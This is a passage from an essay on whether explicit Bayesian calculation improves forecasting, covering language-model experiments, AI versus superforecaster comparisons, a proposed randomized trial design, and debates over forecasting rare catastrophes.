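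Explicit Bayesian calculation can correct a language model's mistake of ignoring its prior. In an experiment in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis saw 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. The model's probability for the hypothesis dropped to 51%, as though it had never had a prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by formula gave 74%. The formula preserved the prior's influence, but the example had no real outcome against which to check whether 74% was more accurate.

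Weighing real evidence is still difficult for language models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 5 had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50% when they judged scientific hypotheses from evidence. Telling models to use a prior of 50%, the true base rate, brought their probabilities somewhat closer to the actual frequencies but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. Training models to earn good scores improved both. None of these 2026 studies repeats the Bayesian prompt from 2025, so its effect on current models is unknown. But they suggest that choosing likelihoods is now a bigger obstacle than doing the multiplication.

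### How AI compares with superforecasters

The models in the prompt study were weak forecasters by current standards. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'.

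The human forecasts in that comparison were from 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, and that AI systems might be copying the market prices they saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objections are reasonable. Dominus found no entry that demonstrably beat the market after correction.

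A more recent comparison had a similar result. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and writes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

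This success doesn't show that explicit Bayesian calculation is useful either. The Forecasting Research Institute says Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, filters it and combines forecasts from several models. Any of those steps could improve accuracy without Bayes' rule. Murphy's results also come from questions that had already resolved, and *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* warns that such tests can leak the answers. Murphy estimates that 1.5% of his search results contained later information. This leakage matters most for his comparisons with other systems, and less for comparisons in which both methods used the same evidence.

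### From models to people

Double counting misleads people in the same way it misleads models. Murphy's comparison is another reason for people to be cautious, because a forecaster may judge a whole body of evidence well and still be poor at putting a number on each piece.

The effect of prompting a model to reason as a Bayesian is a poor guide to the effect of teaching a person to do so. The model receives the instruction once and gets no feedback, whereas a person can practise, see the results and learn when the method is misleading. The Good Judgment Project's course, which included advice on updating, improved people's accuracy, although nobody knows which part of it helped.

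People and models may also need different corrections. The people in Edwards's poker-chip experiments stayed too close to their priors, so multiplying likelihood ratios would have moved them in the right direction. The model in *AutoDiscovery* abandoned its prior, and the formula helped by keeping its estimates closer to that prior. In the prompt study, the models' forecasts became more extreme but no better informed. The same would happen to a person who already overreacts to news and then multiplies those overreactions together.

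## What evidence would credit the method

To credit explicit calculation, we would need to know how common it is among ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and GJP didn't record this.

### How many ordinary forecasters calculate

Suppose a tournament of 10,000 forecasters produces 200 superforecasters, and 120 of them calculate with Bayes' rule. Most superforecasters would then use the method, but whether this is evidence that the method helps depends on how many of the other 9,800 forecasters also use it.

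| Forecasters who calculate | Calculators who become superforecasters | Others who become superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
| 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 80 of 9,000 (0.9%) |

People who calculate are just as likely as others to reach the top if there are 6,000 of them, but more than 13 times as likely if there are only 1,000.

Few superforecasters seem to calculate, but this counts against the method less than it might appear to. If 10 of the 200 calculate, and only 100 people in the whole crowd do, then 10% of calculators become superforecasters, compared with 1.9% of everyone else.

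It wouldn't be expensive to find the missing number, the share of forecasters who calculate explicitly. Researchers could pick about 400 forecasters at random and ask them to save their working on a few questions. If the true share were 10%, a sample of this size would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of it.

### Why a higher success rate would not be proof

People who calculate with Bayes' rule could become superforecasters at 13 times the rate of other people even if calculating didn't improve their forecasts. Able and keen people are more likely to learn Bayes' rule, but also to read widely and revise their forecasts often. Suppose the crowd contains 1,250 such people and only they can become superforecasters.

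| Group | People | Superforecasters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and keen, calculate | 750 | 120 | 16% |
| Able and keen, don't calculate | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| Everyone else who calculates | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone else who doesn't | 8,500 | 0 | 0% |

As before, 12% of calculators and 0.9% of the others reach the top. But able and keen people do equally well with or without the method. The overall difference is due only to confounding, since three quarters of calculators are able and keen, compared with about 6% of the others.

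Confounding can also hide a real benefit. If forecasters turned to the formula because they were struggling, its users might reach the top no more often than anyone else, even though it had improved their scores.

### Matching, following and random assignment

The weakest remedy is matching, or comparing forecasters who calculate with forecasters of similar ability and keenness who don't. It works perfectly in the invented example because we know who is able and keen, but real tests measure these traits much less accurately. If a test captures half of the variation in keenness, matching people on their test scores removes only about half of the distortion that keenness causes.

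Researchers can also match on the wrong things. Suppose calculating leads people to revise their forecasts more often, and the extra revisions make them more accurate. Comparing only people who revise equally often would then hide part of the method's benefit. It is safer to match people on traits they had before they learned the method.

Following the same people as they take up the method is better, because comparing each person with their earlier self removes the effect of lasting traits, including unmeasured ones. But a person's forecasts might improve because of something else that changed at the same time, such as reading more news.

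People might also take up a new method after a bad season, when they would probably have improved anyway. If scores in successive seasons have a correlation of 0.65, someone who was one standard deviation worse than average should recover about 35% of that distance without changing anything. In GJP's training experiment, people's standardised scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the recovery would be nearly 0.09, while each of GJP's first-season courses improved scores by only about 0.12. A researcher could allow for this recovery by also following people who had an equally bad season and kept their old method. Experience alone is less likely to explain an improvement, since GJP's veterans were not significantly more accurate than its newcomers.

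Random assignment deals with all these problems, because being keen or having just had a bad year doesn't affect which group a person is put in. The groups can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. GJP randomly assigned people to whole courses but never to the calculation alone.

### A trial of explicit calculation

Tetlock and colleagues credit GJP's victory to several innovations at once. A trial of explicit calculation should change only one thing.

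A calculation group would learn to write down a prior, estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of news and compute the new probability. A judgment group would have equally long lessons on comparison classes and on telling strong evidence from weak, but would choose each new probability by feel. Comparing the two groups' scores would test the method. An untrained group is also necessary because, without it, equal scores in the trained groups would not show whether both courses had helped or neither had.

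Participants would work alone and forecast the same questions on the same dates, so nobody could gain by choosing easy questions, updating more often or copying a teammate. Sending everyone the same articles would also help separate skill at weighing evidence from skill at finding it.

The researchers would need to check that participants followed instructions. Software could require a prior and a likelihood ratio from the calculation group, and a written explanation of similar length from the judgment group. It should save both the computed probability and each person's final forecast, since people may overrule the formula. Some of Edwards's students seem to have chosen their likelihood ratios to get the result they wanted, so it would be worth hiding the computed probability from a random half of the calculation group until they had entered their ratios.

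The main analysis should compare the full groups as assigned, including people who ignored their instructions. If only half of the calculation group calculates, and doing so improves their scores by 0.12, the group's average improves by 0.06. Comparing the judgment group with only the people who calculated would reintroduce confounding, because those people are probably the keenest in their group. If the assignment doesn't affect the scores of people who ignore it, we can recover the benefit of 0.12 by dividing 0.06 by one half.

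Dropouts cause a similar problem, because tedious arithmetic might drive away the people who are worse at it and make the rest look better. The risk is serious in long studies. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out of the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A trial could pay people to finish and keep scoring the last forecasts of those who left.

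The researchers should also announce in advance which score will decide the result. The obvious choice is the average standardised Brier score. If they could choose afterwards among ten independent measures, a useless method would have a 40% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test on at least one of them.

### How many people it would need

The size of the trial depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. A reasonable choice is 0.06, about half the gain from GJP's first-season courses and worth roughly a 5% improvement in Brier score. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

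*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 / 0.06)² ≈ 270.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it exists (its power). The 0.25 is the standard deviation of GJP's scores, and it already includes the variation due to luck in each person's result.

A trial with three groups of 270 would need 810 people, far fewer than GJP had in its first season. GJP's comparison of its probability and scenario courses was less than half that size and had less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06. Detecting a benefit of 0.03 would take nearly 1,100 people per group, so this trial could not rule out a benefit that small.

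A trial of accuracy would also miss any benefit to the people who use the forecasts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, says that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers. A written prior and likelihood ratios might let them question the reasoning behind a forecast, even if the forecast were no more accurate.

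### Rare events and large harms

If the forecasters who calculated won this trial, that would be evidence that explicit Bayesian calculation helps on questions like GJP's, which resolved within months and had plausible answers between 10% and 90%. It would be much weaker evidence that calculation helps in forecasting rare disasters.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has long argued that yes-or-no forecasts are a poor guide to extreme risks. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish bets that pay a fixed amount from real situations in which the loss can be of any size. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, later call superforecasting a "masquerade" and say that using tournaments to assess extreme risks violates elementary probability theory.

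Their argument concerns quantities with "fat tails", such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few enormous events can outweigh all the others. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a war kills more than *x* people. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for how much wars above some threshold *K* add to the expected number of deaths:

*K* × *P*(*K*) + the integral of *P*(*x*) over all *x* above *K*.

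A tournament question about whether deaths will exceed *K* tests only *P*(*K*). The integral depends on how quickly larger wars become less likely. If *P*(*x*) falls in proportion to 1/*x*^α, with α above 1, the whole expression equals *K* × *P*(*K*) × α/(α − 1).

Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance to a war that kills more than a million people. One thinks the tail exponent α is 2, which makes the expected toll from such wars 200,000. The other thinks α is 1.1, which makes it 1.1 million. Their Brier scores would still be identical. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite expected toll, and Taleb and his co-authors put α below 1 for pandemics. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it would still depend mostly on the very largest disasters.

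Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that GJP was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, not to measure extreme risks. They see the two approaches as complementary, because better forecasters can catch more real threats with the same number of false alarms. In their illustration, a government that wants to catch half of all real threats would get false alarms in 16% of harmless cases from superforecasters and 31% from ordinary forecasters. How many false alarms to accept is a separate decision. They also argue that anyone who recommends precautions is judging probabilities, since no government can prepare for every frightening scenario.

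Taleb and colleagues deny that the approaches are complementary. They ask for proof that improving an estimate of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference. When Tetlock's group challenged them to publish the results of Taleb's own strategies for hedging against disasters, they answered that it was unscientific to base a general claim on a single track record. They are right about that, though the Good Judgment Project's evidence comes from many forecasters and hundreds of questions.

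The two sides have similar views on what GJP's results show about rare disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect GJP's methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested the methods on extreme risks. Under Taleb's formula, forecasts could still be useful in principle, because anyone who knew *P*(*x*) for every *x* could calculate the expected harm. But the most important of these probabilities are the hardest to check.

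Suppose a kind of disaster has a true chance of 0.1%, and a forecaster says 0.01%. This tenfold error worsens the expected Brier score by less than a millionth. The forecaster would have to answer about 20,000 independent questions before the expected loss from this error was twice the typical effect of luck. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalises forecasters who call an event nearly impossible if it then happens. With that rule, the test would still take about 11,000 questions.

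Bayes' rule wouldn't correct such an error, because when probabilities are this small, a prior ten times too low makes the answer about ten times too low. People also find it hard to state such priors consistently. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters may be less easily swayed by the wording, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

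Useful evidence may be scarce too. Karger describes a later project that brought together people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and people who put it at 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. If both sides think the evidence is almost equally likely whoever is right, Bayes' rule will barely narrow the gap.

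### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered topics well outside GJP's usual range, from renewable energy to human extinction. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of those questions have resolved. The biggest surprises were in AI. This table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

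| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four pieces of evidence all depended on how quickly AI improved in general, so they aren't independent. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If they amount to only one piece of evidence, the ratio is roughly between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

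Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts and much more accurate than educated members of the public. The superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, though the experts' forecast of the cost of clean hydrogen was further off than the superforecasters'. But individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

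Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they and the general public underestimated it more than anyone else over the previous 18 months. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median one-year forecasts for AI tests were mostly about right.

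These results don't test explicit calculation, because they don't compare people who calculated with people who didn't. Bayes' rule might have helped. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance that AI was on a fast trend and an 80% chance that it was on a slow one. A test result three times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one would raise the 20% to 43%, and a second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 69%. Someone who did this calculation after each surprise might have changed their mind sooner than someone who relied on judgment, or might have dismissed each result by giving it a likelihood ratio close to one. A trial that included questions about AI could measure which happens more often.

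It will take much longer to learn who is right about the distant future. People's accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their estimates of the risks by 2100. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, warns of limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long-range forecasts or events unlike past ones.

For questions that resolve after 2030, FRI rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Superforecasters did better than experts at this, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. If a trial scored forecasters the same way, a method could score well by making people think alike, even if it didn't make their forecasts more accurate.

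Researchers could avoid the long wait by using an artificial world. Alexander reports that FRI is already testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can replay a game from the same position as often as they like. If a war breaks out in one game in a thousand, 100,000 replays would usually measure its probability to within about 10% of its value. The calculation and judgment groups could then both forecast this war, and researchers could score them by how close they came to the measured probability instead of by whether the war happened. But *Freeciv* has fixed rules that players can learn, so the forecasters would know much more about what could happen than anyone forecasting a real war.
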